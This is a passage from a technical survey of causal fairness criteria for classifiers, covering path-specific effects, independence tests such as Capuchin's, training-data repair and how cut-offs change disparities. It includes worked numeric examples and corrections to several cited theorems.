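2. Recalculate the rating as if S were 0 along the objectionable path: 0 + 10 + 7 = 17.
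3. Calculate the score from the corrected rating: 10 + 0.5 × 17 = 18.5.

Averaging would replace the 7 points of noise with the noise's mean, which is zero. If training met the constraint by removing the weight on S → I and kept the other weights unchanged, the applicant would score 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 and get no credit for an unusually good interview.

The corrected score of 18.5 equals that of the cancelling predictor, O′. Chiappa's method therefore also produces scores that are fair along the chosen paths but not justifiably fair. If S → A → I → O is objectionable too, the correction grows to 2.5 points and the score becomes A + 0.5I − 2.5S. With the test fixed, group 1 now scores one point lower, so this score is not even A-fair. So a user who forbids a path through an admissible variable can satisfy a path-specific rule only by violating the variable-based rule.

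The correction depends on the equations being correct. If the real relationship between group and rating is not linear, the inferred noise will depend on S and carry unfair influence back into the score. Chiappa addresses this by inferring hidden variables with a neural network and penalizing any dependence of those variables on S.

In an earlier version of the work, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) tested their method on Berkeley data altered to favour men. It was 67.1% accurate, compared with 71.6% for a predictor that used department and gender and 67.9% for one that used only department, so it lost little accuracy beyond what came from the added bias. On census data, the task was to predict income without the direct influence of sex or its influence through marital status. They put the accuracy of Nabi and Shpitser's approach at 72%, against 82% with no constraint. Their own method was 79.4%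 accurate after 15,000 training steps but fell to 74.0% after 20,000, which they describe as the level of a dummy classifier. The unfair influence remaining in the census predictions cannot be measured independently, because it depends on the assumed graph.

These methods suit tables with a few columns. In *SPARC*, Tian, He and colleagues study medical images, where estimating the necessary probabilities is impractical. In their graph, a patient's sex S influences the image X both directly and through the diagnosis Y, and the classifier's output O depends only on the image. They forbid the path S → X → O and allow S → Y → X → O, which makes the diagnosis a resolving variable. They prove that the forbidden effect is zero if X is independent of S given Y. To approximate this independence, they use one network to mask parts of the image and another trained to predict the patient's sex from the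 masked image and the diagnosis.

On two sets of chest X-rays and a lung cancer dataset, the dependence between output and sex given the diagnosis fell by roughly 80% to 90%, while accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points or less. The size of the drop in dependence is uncertain for CheXpert, one of the X-ray sets. The main results give a remaining dependence of 0.0012, but a table that varies the masking strength gives 0.0037 at the setting that matches the main results for the other two datasets.

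The graph makes the problem easier than path-specific fairness usually is. Without hidden common causes, the forbidden effect is

$$\sum_y P(y \mid S=0)\,[P(o \mid S=1, y) - P(o \mid S=0, y)]$$

Equalized odds makes every term zero, so in this graph the older statistical criterion is enough. It also allows any bias in the label. Tian and colleagues cite a health-care algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients because it had learned from costs instead of medical need. If cost were the label, that bias would lie on the permitted path.

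### Choosing variables or choosing paths

Choosing an admissible set forbids every path that avoids it. If the path condition holds, no such path exists, so every path-specific effect along forbidden paths is zero, both for each individual and on average. The condition does not rule out effects along paths through A. If interviewers stopped favouring group 1, so that I = A + N_I, the hiring score would satisfy the path condition, but S → A → I → O would still contribute 1 point, and someone who had forbidden that path would still object.

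The converse fails too. Zero effect along the forbidden paths implies neither the path condition, as the cancelling predictor shows, nor justifiable fairness. In the two-department college, changing gender only along the direct arrow leaves the average admission rate at one quarter, so the average path-specific effect is zero even though the college is not justifiably fair. An individual-level definition, such as Chiappa's, would detect the discrimination.

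Some rules are easy to state in terms of paths but can't be stated with the variables in the original graph. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022), which argues that such constraints can leave all parties worse off, describes a college that considers race directly under an affirmative action policy. The college wants to exclude race's influence on test scores through educational opportunities, except where those opportunities improve applicants' actual preparation. No admissible variable lies on the direct arrow from race to decision. Educational opportunities are also a recanting witness, because they affect test scores both directly and through preparation. The path-specific effect is therefore well defined but not identifiable.

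One can often still express such a rule with variables by adding a node to the graph. The college could add a variable between race and the decision for race as entered on the application form. If it declares this entry and preparation admissible, the only path that avoids both is the one it wants to forbid. In the hiring example, the company could add a node for the test result the classifier receives, separate from the result the interviewer sees. With only the new node admissible, S → A → I → O becomes objectionable. Fixing the classifier's copy and switching S changes the score by 0.5 × (3 + 2) = 2.5 points, and the auditor can calculate this without knowing what anyone's test result would be in both groups.

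*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) uses a related idea, replacing path-specific counterfactuals with interventions on an expanded graph. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate it by dividing smoking into nicotine and smoke, since a nicotine patch supplies nicotine without smoke. The interpretation is convincing only when the parts can really vary separately, as an entry on a form and a person's upbringing can. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) instead redefines the path-specific effect so that it remains identifiable when there is a recanting witness. The redefined effect is a different quantity, and it does not distinguish population 1 from population 2.

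Choosing paths also takes more work than classifying variables. Kilbertus and colleagues call judging every path "tedious in practice". If there are 20 variables between S and O and every possible forward arrow is present, there are 2²⁰ directed paths, just over a million, but only 20 variables to classify.

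## When the guarantee carries over to a trained classifier

The path theorem applies to a classifier's output O, but the training data contain the label Y. Salimi and colleagues connect O and Y with an independence test on the training data. If the data pass, every classifier that follows the label closely enough is justifiably fair, even if the causal graph is unknown. Two later papers replace the test with a condition on the causal paths from the sensitive attribute S to Y, but that condition does not guarantee a fair classifier.

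### An independence test for training data

Salimi and colleagues call a classifier *reasonable* if its output follows the label's distribution for every combination of inputs x:

$$P(O=1 \mid X=x) \approx P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$$

They need an assumption of this kind because a classifier that ignored its training data could discriminate however fair the data were. Corollary 3.8 in *Capuchin* states that a reasonable classifier is justifiably fair if the data pass either of two tests:

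- The *input test*: given the classifier's admissible inputs, the label is independent of its other inputs.
- The *database test*: the classifier reads every admissible variable, and given these variables the label is independent of all the others in the database.

A lender's classifier might use income, which is admissible, and postcode, which is inadmissible and related to race. The data pass the input test if people with the same income repay equally often in every postcode. Postcode then does not help predict repayment once income is known, and a classifier that reproduces the repayment rates does not use it.

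As printed, both conditions cover only the inadmissible variables, which by definition exclude S. A classifier whose only input is gender would therefore pass the input test automatically. The versions above include S, as Salimi and colleagues do in a later proof.

Data that pass the database test also pass the input test for any classifier whose inputs include all the admissible variables. The database test therefore suits an organisation that publishes data without knowing which other inputs people will choose.

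### Why passing the test is enough

Suppose the data pass the input test, every combination of inputs occurs in them, and the classifier reproduces the label's probabilities exactly. With X_A for the admissible inputs,

$$P(O=1 \mid X=x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x) = P(Y=1 \mid X_A=x_A)$$

The first equality holds because the classifier is reasonable, and the second because of the independence. So the probability of a positive output depends only on the admissible inputs. Justifiable fairness concerns only interventions that fix every admissible variable. After such an intervention, switching S cannot change the distribution of O.

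This argument assumes nothing about the causal graph except that O depends only on the inputs. It also concerns the function the classifier has learned, so the guarantee still holds if the applicant pool changes, as long as the new applicants' combinations of inputs occurred in the training data.

Salimi and colleagues reach the result through a more general theorem, Theorem 3.7, about the Markov boundary of O, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about O. A classifier is justifiably fair if this boundary lies within A. Their proof writes the effect of an intervention as a weighted average:

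$$P(O=o \mid do(S=s), do(A=a)) = \sum_z w_s(z)\,P(O=o \mid S=s, A=a, Z=z)$$

Here Z contains the parents of the admissible variables, and the weights sum to 1. If A contains the boundary, S and Z provide no information about O once A is known. Every probability in the sum then equals P(O = o | A = a), so their weighted average does too, for every value of s. The same steps work for every larger set K. The proof does not assume faithfulness. If faithfulness held, the boundary of O would consist of its parents, and the result would follow directly from the path theorem.

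### Fair classifiers that fail the test

The boundary theorem's condition is stricter than the path condition. In the graph S → A → I → O, the classifier reads only the inadmissible variable I. Every path from S to O passes through the admissible variable A, so the classifier is justifiably fair. But the theorem does not apply, because the Markov boundary of O is I, which is inadmissible.

In two earlier admissions systems, each department sets its own entrance test. The first of these has this structure, and its data fail the input test whenever the entrance score predicts the label. The user could make the data pass by declaring the score admissible, but this would also permit other influences on the score, such as chess players' advantage in the second system.

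A failed test does not prove that a classifier is unfair. If the data pass the test and the classifier matches the label exactly, the path condition also holds in the graph without the arrows from inputs that never change the output.

### How closely the classifier must follow the label

The ≈ in the definition of a reasonable classifier does not specify how much error is acceptable. Suppose the data pass the input test and the classifier's approval probability is always within 2 percentage points of the true repayment rate. With the admissible variables fixed, each group's approval rate is within 2 points of the same number, so the groups differ by at most 4 points.

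A small average error does not give such a bound. The classifier may be accurate for almost everyone but far off for a rare combination of income and postcode, and an intervention on income can make that combination common.

Many classifiers also turn a probability into a yes-or-no decision, which is not reasonable in the literal sense. If 51% of similar applicants repay their loans, a classifier with a 50% cut-off approves all of them. This does no harm when the estimates are exact and the data pass the input test, because the estimate then depends only on income, and so does the decision. Near the cut-off, however, a tiny error can have a large effect. If the true repayment rate at some income is exactly 50%, and the classifier estimates 50.1% for one postcode and 49.9% for another, it will approve every applicant with that income in the first postcode and none in the second.

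### Combinations that never occur

Both the direct proof and the one by Salimi and colleagues need *positivity*, meaning that the relevant combinations of values occur in the data. Suppose all the men in a country and none of the women have done military service, and an employer declares service admissible. A classifier that hires everyone who has served and one that hires all men would then make identical decisions on every record.

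The data pass both tests because everyone with the same service record has the same gender. If an intervention gave everyone a service record, the first classifier would hire everyone, while the second would hire only the men. The second is unfair and would reject a woman who had served abroad.

The boundary theorem fails here because O has two Markov boundaries, service and gender, each of which makes the other uninformative about the output. The formula in the proof also requires the hiring rate for women who have served, which does not exist. Salimi and colleagues prove in an appendix that the boundary is unique when every combination of values has a positive probability, but they do not include this condition in the theorem. A deterministic classifier cannot meet the condition when O is one of the variables, since each combination of inputs has only one possible output. The boundary of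 O is still unique if every combination of the other variables' values has a positive probability.

Withholding gender would remove the problem in this example, but an inadmissible variable that coincided with gender, such as the title (Mr or Ms) on the application form, could bring it back. An analyst can find such exact dependencies in the data and remove the redundant columns. Rare combinations are harder to handle. If one woman in a thousand had served, positivity would hold, but the classifier would have few examples of such women to learn from.

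### Which inputs are safe

The simplest way to pass the input test is to train only on admissible variables. This leaves no other inputs to test, and the guarantee does not depend on how well the classifier predicts or on whether every combination of values occurs. Salimi and colleagues call this approach naive because dropping even one inadmissible variable can reduce accuracy. It also does not help someone who must publish the full dataset.

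Galhotra and colleagues look for further variables that a classifier can use safely. Their setting is data integration, in which a company joins new tables to an existing dataset and may obtain thousands of new columns. They identify two kinds of safe variable:

1. Some variables carry no information about the sensitive attribute once the relevant admissible variables are known. The entrance test score in the example above is one of these, since it is independent of gender given the department.
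2. Others may carry such information but do not help to predict the label once the other inputs are known. The best possible classifier ignores them.

Unlike the input test, this approach can accept an inadmissible variable that helps prediction, but it needs a stronger assumption. Galhotra and colleagues assume faithfulness so that they can infer from an independence in the data that the graph has no forbidden path.

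This guarantee covers only the Bayes-optimal predictor, which makes the best possible use of its inputs. A classifier trained on a small sample might still use a variable of the second kind because of chance patterns in the data. The guarantee also concerns A-fairness, not justifiable fairness.

One of their lemmas states that an output is A-fair if it is independent of S given A. Without faithfulness, the altered version of College II is a counterexample, since it satisfied conditional parity while discriminating against qualified men. The lemma holds if the distribution that includes the output is faithful to the graph. The output is then also justifiably fair, because A must intercept every directed path from S to the output. Faithfulness in the original data is not enough, because training can create a new cancellation.

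Galhotra and colleagues give two algorithms. SeqSel tests candidate variables one at a time, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and the risk of false results grows with the number of tests. GrpSel tests groups of variables and splits a group only if it fails. If three of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, repeated halving would take about 60 tests.

Testing variables separately works only if variables that are uninformative on their own are also uninformative together. This holds under faithfulness, but not in general. Suppose the first digit of a customer number is a random 0 or 1, and the second digit equals the first for men and differs from it for women. Each digit alone is uninformative about gender, but the two together determine it.

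Another method, FairCFS (*Fair Causal Feature Selection*, 2023), starts from the label's Markov boundary, which contains the most useful variables for prediction. This boundary can include effects of the label that the sensitive attribute may also influence, so FairCFS uses the sensitive attribute's Markov boundary to exclude variables that would connect the prediction to that attribute. On seven datasets, its accuracy was comparable to that of eight other feature selection methods, and its predictions were fairer.

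### A condition on paths to the label

In *CausalPre*, Zheng and colleagues restate the path theorem for data. They write that if every causal path from S to the label Y passes through an admissible variable, then any reasonable classifier trained on the data is justifiably fair. The restatement is false because a classifier can learn from variables that the label influences.

Suppose that half of the patients in each of two groups have a disease (Y), which often causes a symptom. Doctors record the symptom (I) more readily for patients in group 1. The graph is S → I ← Y, no variable is admissible, and

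$$P(I=1) = 0.1 + 0.4S + 0.4Y$$

| Group | Disease | Share of patients | Symptom recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 25% | 10% |
| 0 | Yes | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | No | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | Yes | 25% | 90% |

No path leads from S to Y, so the data satisfy Zheng and colleagues' condition. Of the patients with a recorded symptom, 70% have the disease, compared with 30% of the others. If a classifier uses only the recorded symptom to decide whom to refer to a specialist, the most accurate rule is to refer exactly the patients who have one. This rule refers 30% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, although the disease is equally common in both. Nothing in the graph causes S, so intervening on S gives the same rates, and the classifier is not even ∅-fair.

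A classifier that is reasonable in the literal sense, referring 70% of patients with a recorded symptom and 30% of those without, would still refer 42% of group 0 and 58% of group 1. The cut-off therefore does not cause the difference in referral rates between the groups.

Zheng and colleagues define a reasonable classifier as one that receives all the attributes, including the sensitive ones. The probability of disease with the group as a second input is as follows.

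| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom recorded | 83% | 64% |
| No symptom recorded | 36% | 17% |

A classifier that refers patients with these probabilities refers half of each group, so it is ∅-fair. But if an intervention sets the symptom to "recorded" for everyone, the classifier refers 83% of group 0 and 64% of group 1, so it is not {I}-fair and therefore not justifiably fair. With a cut-off at 50%, the referral rates return to 30% and 70%.

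The example violates none of the paper's stated assumptions. Every combination of values occurs, and the distribution is faithful to the graph. An appendix to *CausalPre* discusses how the restatement differs from the original theorem, but it explains only that one describes data and the other a classifier. It does not exclude arrows from the label to other attributes. The derivation of the method does exclude them, without mentioning it, by splitting the joint distribution into

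$$P(\text{all other attributes}) \times P(Y \mid \text{parents of } Y)$$

This is correct only if the label influences no other attribute. In the example it would make the symptom independent of the disease.

Given positivity, the restatement is true if three further conditions hold: the label influences none of the inputs, it shares no unrecorded cause with them, and the classifier's inputs include all of the label's parents. The label then depends on the inputs only through its parents, so a classifier that matches the label exactly can replace it in the graph, and the path theorem applies.

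The input test of Salimi and colleagues detects the problem without requiring us to know the arrows in the causal graph. With no admissible variables, the test requires the label to be independent of the symptom. The data fail this test because the disease rate is 70% with the symptom and 30% without it.

The test also explains why the error does not affect the data that CausalPre produces. CausalPre draws new labels using only admissible attributes and "additional" ones that S does not influence. Given these, the new labels are independent of everything else, so a reasonable classifier does not use the other attributes.

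### A hidden cause in place of the label

LatentPre, a later method by Zheng and colleagues, relies on the same restatement, and here the error does affect the result. The method adds an unrecorded attribute to its model of a fair world. In their scholarship example, the sensitive attribute is socioeconomic status, the inadmissible variables are standardised test scores, and the unrecorded attribute is resilience. Resilience influences both the label, academic success, and the test scores, which also depend on socioeconomic status.

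If resilience alone determined success, this example would have the same structure as the medical one, with resilience as the disease and the test score as the symptom. Every path from socioeconomic status to success satisfies the condition in the restatement, but a classifier that uses the test scores will still favour students from richer families.

The processed data retain the test scores but not the unrecorded attribute. A classifier can therefore learn about resilience only through inadmissible attributes, which socioeconomic status also influences. Removing these attributes before training would restore the guarantee, but it would also remove the information that the method was designed to preserve.

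Zheng and colleagues check that the unrecorded attribute is almost independent of the sensitive ones. Passing this check does not make a classifier fair, as shown by the medical example, where the disease is completely independent of the patient's group. Zheng and colleagues attribute the discrimination that remained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, partly to powerful classifiers that exploit "spurious" correlations. Another explanation is that their model creates a real correlation between the label and inadmissible attributes, which a reasonable classifier would use.

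The same structure explains why the database test requires a classifier to take every admissible variable as input. Suppose qualification is admissible and fully determines the label, while an interviewer's rating depends on both qualification and gender. Given qualification, the rating does not help predict the label. But if the classifier lacks qualification as an input, it uses the rating as a substitute, and gender then influences its predictions through the rating.

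### Fair labels and unfair predictions

Before either restatement appeared, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, had studied when training creates a disparity that is absent from the labels. They compare the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between their average labels, ignoring signs. The difference is the *introduced total variation*:

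$$|E(O \mid S=1) - E(O \mid S=0)| - |E(Y \mid S=1) - E(Y \mid S=0)|$$

In one example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. Its only input is the applicant's degree, either mathematics or statistics. Of the men, 80% have a degree in mathematics, compared with 20% of the women. Mathematicians pass the test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by

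$$(0.8 - 0.2) \times (0.51 - 0.49) = 0.012$$

If training minimises the number of wrong predictions, the best model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6. If training minimises the mean squared error instead, the best model outputs the probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, and the gap remains 0.012.

Both models satisfy justifiable fairness if degree is admissible and violate it otherwise. The standard limits the paths through which gender may influence a prediction, but not the size of the influence along a permitted path.

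Ashurst and colleagues derive a graphical criterion for when the best possible predictor may have to introduce a gap. Some input must meet two conditions:

- An active path connects it to the sensitive attribute.
- It is *requisite*, meaning that the graph allows it to help predict the label even when the other inputs are known.

If no input meets both conditions, some optimal predictor introduces no gap, because it uses only the requisite inputs and these have the same distribution in both groups. If an input does meet both, then in at least one model with that graph, every optimal predictor introduces a gap. The criterion can therefore rule out an incentive to introduce a gap, but it cannot show that a particular system has one.

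Whether the guarantee carries over depends partly on the loss function, which scores errors during training. Under mean squared error or cross-entropy, the best prediction is the expected label given the inputs, which makes the best predictor reasonable in Salimi and colleagues' sense. There is then an incentive to introduce a gap only if the sensitive attribute is not an input and still has an active path to the label given the inputs. Otherwise, knowing the group does not change the expected label given the inputs, so averaging the predictions over each group gives that group's true average label. In the hiring example, degree blocks the path from gender to the test result, so there is no such incentive under these losses.

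A second example has such an incentive. A model predicts the result of a final music test from an initial test that is biased against women. Musical aptitude influences both tests, and gender influences only the first. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. Among people with high aptitude, all of the men and 90% of the women pass the initial test, and 95% of each group pass the final test. Among people with low aptitude, 5% pass each test.

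Men and women pass the final test equally often, so the labels have no gap. But predictions that minimise mean squared error have a gap of 0.04, and predictions that minimise the number of errors have a gap of 0.05. This graph also satisfies the condition in Zheng and colleagues' restatement, with aptitude as the unrecorded common cause.

Giving the model gender as an input removes the gap under mean squared error, because the model can then correct for the bias in the initial test. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this works in general for losses of this kind. But a model that uses gender is not justifiably fair. Women who failed the initial test receive a prediction of 0.14 instead of 0.10, while women who passed receive 0.903 instead of 0.905, slightly less than men who passed receive. They acknowledge that talented women who passed may find this unfair.

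Their solution thus conflicts with the one justifiable fairness suggests, which is to withhold both gender and the biased test. The classifier would then have no other inputs, so it would give every applicant the same prediction.

To find out how often gaps arise, Ashurst and colleagues generated random six-variable models that satisfied their criteria. Of 1,000 models that satisfied the general criterion, 20% had an introduced gap above 0.01 when training minimised the number of errors. Of 1,000 that satisfied the stricter criterion, 16% had a gap that large under the better-behaved losses. The models' probabilities were randomly generated, so these percentages are not estimates for real hiring or lending data.

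Equalized odds prevents an introduced gap when the label is 0 or 1 and predictions lie between 0 and 1. It makes the average prediction for each value of the label the same in both groups, and so

$$E(O \mid S=1) - E(O \mid S=0) = [P(Y=1 \mid S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid S=0)] \times [E(O \mid Y=1) - E(O \mid Y=0)]$$

The last factor lies between −1 and 1, so the gap in predictions cannot exceed the gap in labels.

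A system that introduces no gap can still be unfair, because the labels may be biased. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) found almost no amplification in COMPAS risk predictions at nearly all cut-offs, although false alarm rates differed between the racial groups.

### What a cut-off does to each path

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, distinguish the gap created by a cut-off from the gap already in the labels. In their simplest example, a company used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men, and gender is the only input to its new system. The most accurate score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. With a cut-off at 0.5, the company hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

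They then divide the gap by causal path. Each person's decision equals the score plus the amount by which the cut-off rounds it up or down, and they calculate the sensitive attribute's influence on each part. They prove that the direct, indirect and spurious effects for the score all equal those for the label. The proof relies on their graph, in which the label comes after the features and influences none of them, unlike in the medical example. Any further disparity in the decisions must then come from the cut-off.

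A cut-off can change the effects along different paths in different ways. Suppose a score equals 0.1 + 0.1S + 0.5W, where W is a qualification that is 0.2 higher on average in group 1. The table compares a qualification spread evenly over a range of width 1 with a simple yes or no, such as having a PhD. (Plecko and Bareinboim describe W as a PhD, but their formulas fit the continuous version.)

| | Direct effect | Effect through the qualification | Total gap |
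|---|---|---|---|
| Score, either version | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Decision, continuous qualification | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Decision, yes-or-no qualification | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the continuous version, the cut-off doubles both effects. In the yes-or-no version, everyone with a PhD scores at least 0.6 and everyone without one at most 0.2, so the decision depends only on the PhD. If the PhD is admissible, the decision is justifiably fair even though the score is not. An audit must therefore examine the decisions as well as the scores. Plecko and Bareinboim argue that regulators should also decide whether permission to use a variable covers the disparity that a cut-off adds.

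### When an admissible variable carries a forbidden influence

Training can also move an influence from a forbidden path to a permitted one. Ashurst and colleagues describe a system that learns from human reviewers to score CVs, using only the applicant's degree as input. The reviewers give 5 points for a degree in either mathematics or statistics, but they unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians, and women make up 80% of the statisticians.

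The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the average score for each degree:

$$0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 4 = 5.6 \text{ for mathematics}, \qquad 0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 4 = 4.4 \text{ for statistics}$$

The system penalises statisticians because most of them are women. If degree is admissible, the system is still justifiably fair, since gender can affect its output only through degree.

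To measure such shifts, Ashurst and colleagues define a *path-specific introduced effect*, the size of the effect along chosen paths to the prediction minus the size of the effect along the corresponding paths to the label. The reviewers value the two degrees equally, so gender has no effect on their scores through degree. Its effect on the system's scores through degree is (0.8 − 0.2) × (5.6 − 4.4) = 0.72, so the introduced effect is also 0.72. The overall gap falls from 2 points to 0.72, so comparing only the totals would suggest the system had reduced the bias.

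An incentive for this kind of effect is possible exactly when one of the chosen paths runs from the sensitive attribute to the prediction through a requisite input, a criterion similar to the one for the overall gap. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that the measure can also help identify proxies, since a seemingly harmless variable such as a degree acts as a proxy for gender when it carries an amplified effect. They warn that methods that suppress the effect along a forbidden path may shift it to a permitted one.

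The input test does not detect the problem, because the system's only input is admissible. The database test does, because gender predicts the reviewers' scores among people with the same degree. But data can pass the database test and still contain the penalty. If someone replaced each applicant's label with a score drawn at random from all applicants with the same degree, gender would no longer predict the label given the degree, but the averages would still be 5.6 and 4.4.

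Removing the penalty requires using gender during training. One can estimate the average score for each combination of degree and gender, then average over gender with the same weights for both degrees. With equal weights, this gives (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 points for mathematics and 5 for statistics. The finished system still uses only the degree, so it remains justifiably fair, and it no longer penalises the degree that more women choose.

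## Repairing training data, and what the experiments found

If training data fail the independence tests, one option is to change the data. Capuchin inserts and deletes rows until the data pass the database test, which requires the label Y to be independent of the sensitive attribute S and the inadmissible variables I, given the admissible variables A. The aim is to change the data as little as possible.

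### From independence to a rule about rows

Database researchers have long studied how to repair tables that break rules about which rows occur, but independence depends on how often rows occur. Salimi and colleagues link independence to such rules through a *multivalued dependency*. Suppose a lender's table records each applicant's income (admissible), postcode (inadmissible) and whether they repaid. The dependency requires that, among applicants with the same income, every postcode that occurs must occur with every repayment outcome that occurs.

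The first columns below contain the small example from *Capuchin*, with loan applicants in place of its letters.

| Income | Postcode | Label | Rows in the data | Published repair | Two insertions | Independent coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | North | Repaid | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.57 |
| Low | North | Defaulted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.43 |
| Low | South | Repaid | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.43 |
| Low | South | Defaulted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
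| High | South | Defaulted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The data break the rule because no low-income applicant in the South has defaulted. Adding a row for one who defaulted would satisfy the rule but not independence, since the repayment rate among low-income applicants would be 60% in the North and 67% in the South.

To account for how often each row occurs, Salimi and colleagues number the copies of each row and treat the copy number as part of the postcode. They then repair the numbered table and remove the numbers. The published repair deletes two rows and adds one. In the repaired table, half of the low-income applicants in each postcode have repaid.

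That rate is lower than either postcode's original rate, 60% in the North and 100% in the South. This happens because the numbering requires each pair of postcode and copy number to occur with both labels, so repayers and defaulters have to be equally common. Independence requires only equal rates in the two postcodes. Inserting two rows would make both rates 67% with fewer changes.

The smallest repair of the numbered table is not always the smallest repair for independence, although *Capuchin* states as a theorem that it is. If all the applicants at some income live in one postcode, and three repaid while one defaulted, the label is trivially independent of postcode and nothing needs repair. But the smallest repair that satisfies the numbered rule is to delete the defaulter. Attaching the copy number to the label instead would preserve the repayment rate but make all postcodes equally common.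 The repaired data pass the test either way, so the error affects their accuracy and not their fairness.

### Three ways to repair

The first method uses a *weighted MaxSAT* solver. Given a list of compulsory and optional logical statements, the solver looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies all the compulsory ones and maximizes the total weight of the optional ones satisfied. Each candidate row gets one true-or-false variable for whether it belongs in the repaired table. A compulsory statement might be that if the table contains a low-income repayer in the South and a low-income defaulter in the North, it must also contain a low-income defaulter in the South. The optional statements are that each existing row stays in the table and each absent row stays out. Salimi and colleagues prove that the solver only needs to consider rows that recombine values already found together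 with the same admissible values.

The second method, *matrix factorisation*, arranges the counts for each combination of admissible values in a grid, with labels along one side and the values of S and I along the other. Within each grid, the label is independent of S and I exactly when the rows are proportional to each other, meaning the grid has rank one. The method searches for a rank-one grid close to the original.

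*Independent coupling* is the simplest. It keeps the distribution of labels and the distribution of S and I at each value a of the admissible variables, and combines them as if they were independent:

$$P'(y,s,i,a) = \frac{P(y,a)\,P(s,i,a)}{P(a)}$$

In the example, five of the seven low-income applicants repaid, so the method assigns a repayment rate of 71% to both postcodes. This produces the fractional counts in the table.

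Salimi and colleagues state that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. They infer this from the hardness of factorising non-negative matrices. Their inference is incomplete, because that result covers factorisations of any rank, and the closest rank-one matrix in squared distance is easy to compute. The repair problem may still be hard, because a repair must use whole rows and change as few as possible. In practice, a program can repair each combination of admissible values separately and run many of these repairs in parallel.

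### From repaired data to new applicants

Capuchin repairs only the training data, while the classifier will judge people whose records nobody has repaired. Lemma 5.1 gives a condition under which the independence carries over. Write P_T for the distribution of the unseen data and P′ for that of the repaired training data. The condition is

$$P_T(s,i \mid a) = P'(s,i \mid a)$$

so that among people with the same admissible values, the sensitive and inadmissible variables must have the same distribution in both datasets.

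As printed, the lemma concludes that the *labels* of the unseen data are independent of S and I given A. Repairing old records cannot make future borrowers' repayment independent in this way. The proof concerns the classifier's output, and the lemma makes sense if O replaces Y in its conclusion.

Independent coupling leaves the distribution of S, I and A unchanged, so the condition holds whenever the original training data and the new data come from the same population. The other two methods satisfy it only approximately. The condition is stricter than necessary for a classifier that reproduces the repaired label probabilities exactly, because that classifier's fairness does not depend on how common each combination of inputs is. However, fairness is not guaranteed for combinations that the repair removed. If MaxSAT deletes every low-income applicant in the South, for example, the repaired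 data does not determine how the classifier treats new applicants from that group.

### The ratio of observational discrimination

To measure the result, Salimi and colleagues introduce the *ratio of observational discrimination* (ROD). It compares the odds of a positive output in the two groups among people with the same values a of the admissible variables in the output's Markov boundary:

$$\text{ROD}(a) = \frac{P(O=1 \mid S=0, a)\,/\,P(O=0 \mid S=0, a)}{P(O=1 \mid S=1, a)\,/\,P(O=0 \mid S=1, a)}$$

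An ROD of 1 means equal odds. If O = 1 is the desirable outcome, a value above 1 means the protected group, S = 1, has worse odds. An auditor needs only records to compute ROD, so they can apply it to a system whose inputs are secret.

*Capuchin* also states that under faithfulness, a classifier is justifiably fair if and only if its ROD is 1. The "if" part is correct when the ratio is 1 for every a and the distribution that includes the classifier's output is faithful, as with Galhotra and colleagues' lemma. The "only if" part fails when an admissible variable is a collider.

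Suppose the applicants of College II, whose choice of department depends on both qualification and gender, face departments with different standards. Department A admits 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, while Department B admits 50% and 10%. Neither considers gender, and the only directed path from gender to admission runs through department, which is admissible, so the college is justifiably fair. If everyone had to apply to A, the college would admit 50% of each gender, and if everyone had to apply to B, it would admit 30% of each.

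| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | ROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | 1.88 |
| B | 28% | 18% | 1.75 |

Both ratios suggest discrimination against women. As in the original College II, they arise because the men in each department are more often qualified than the women. The distribution is faithful, so the proposition's assumption holds. The proof fails because it treats the admissible inputs as if they were all the inputs. Gender is uninformative given both department and qualification, but not given department alone.

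Averaging over a can also hide discrimination. The 2019 experiments pool the ratios with meta-analysis methods, which weight each department and either average the logarithms or combine the counts. In College I, where the departments favour opposite genders, the ratio is 16 in one department and 1/16 in the other. The pooled value is 1, even though this college is the paper's example of hidden discrimination. Zheng and colleagues average the ratios before taking a logarithm, which gives about 8 for this college and reveals the bias. ROD is thus a form of conditional parity and has the same faults.

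### The results of 2019

Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on two datasets that fairness researchers often use. They repaired the training data, trained three kinds of classifier and measured accuracy and ROD on unrepaired test data.

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Records | US census data, about 48,000 people | Offenders in Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014, about 7,000 people |
| Label | High income | Reoffending |
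| Sensitive attribute | Gender | Race |
| Admissible | Age, education, occupation, weekly hours and others | Age, prior convictions, severity of the charge |
| Inadmissible | Marital status | None |

Marital status is treated this way because Adult records household income for married people, and more of the men in the data are married. The way the census recorded income could therefore be part of the reason a classifier learns that men earn more.

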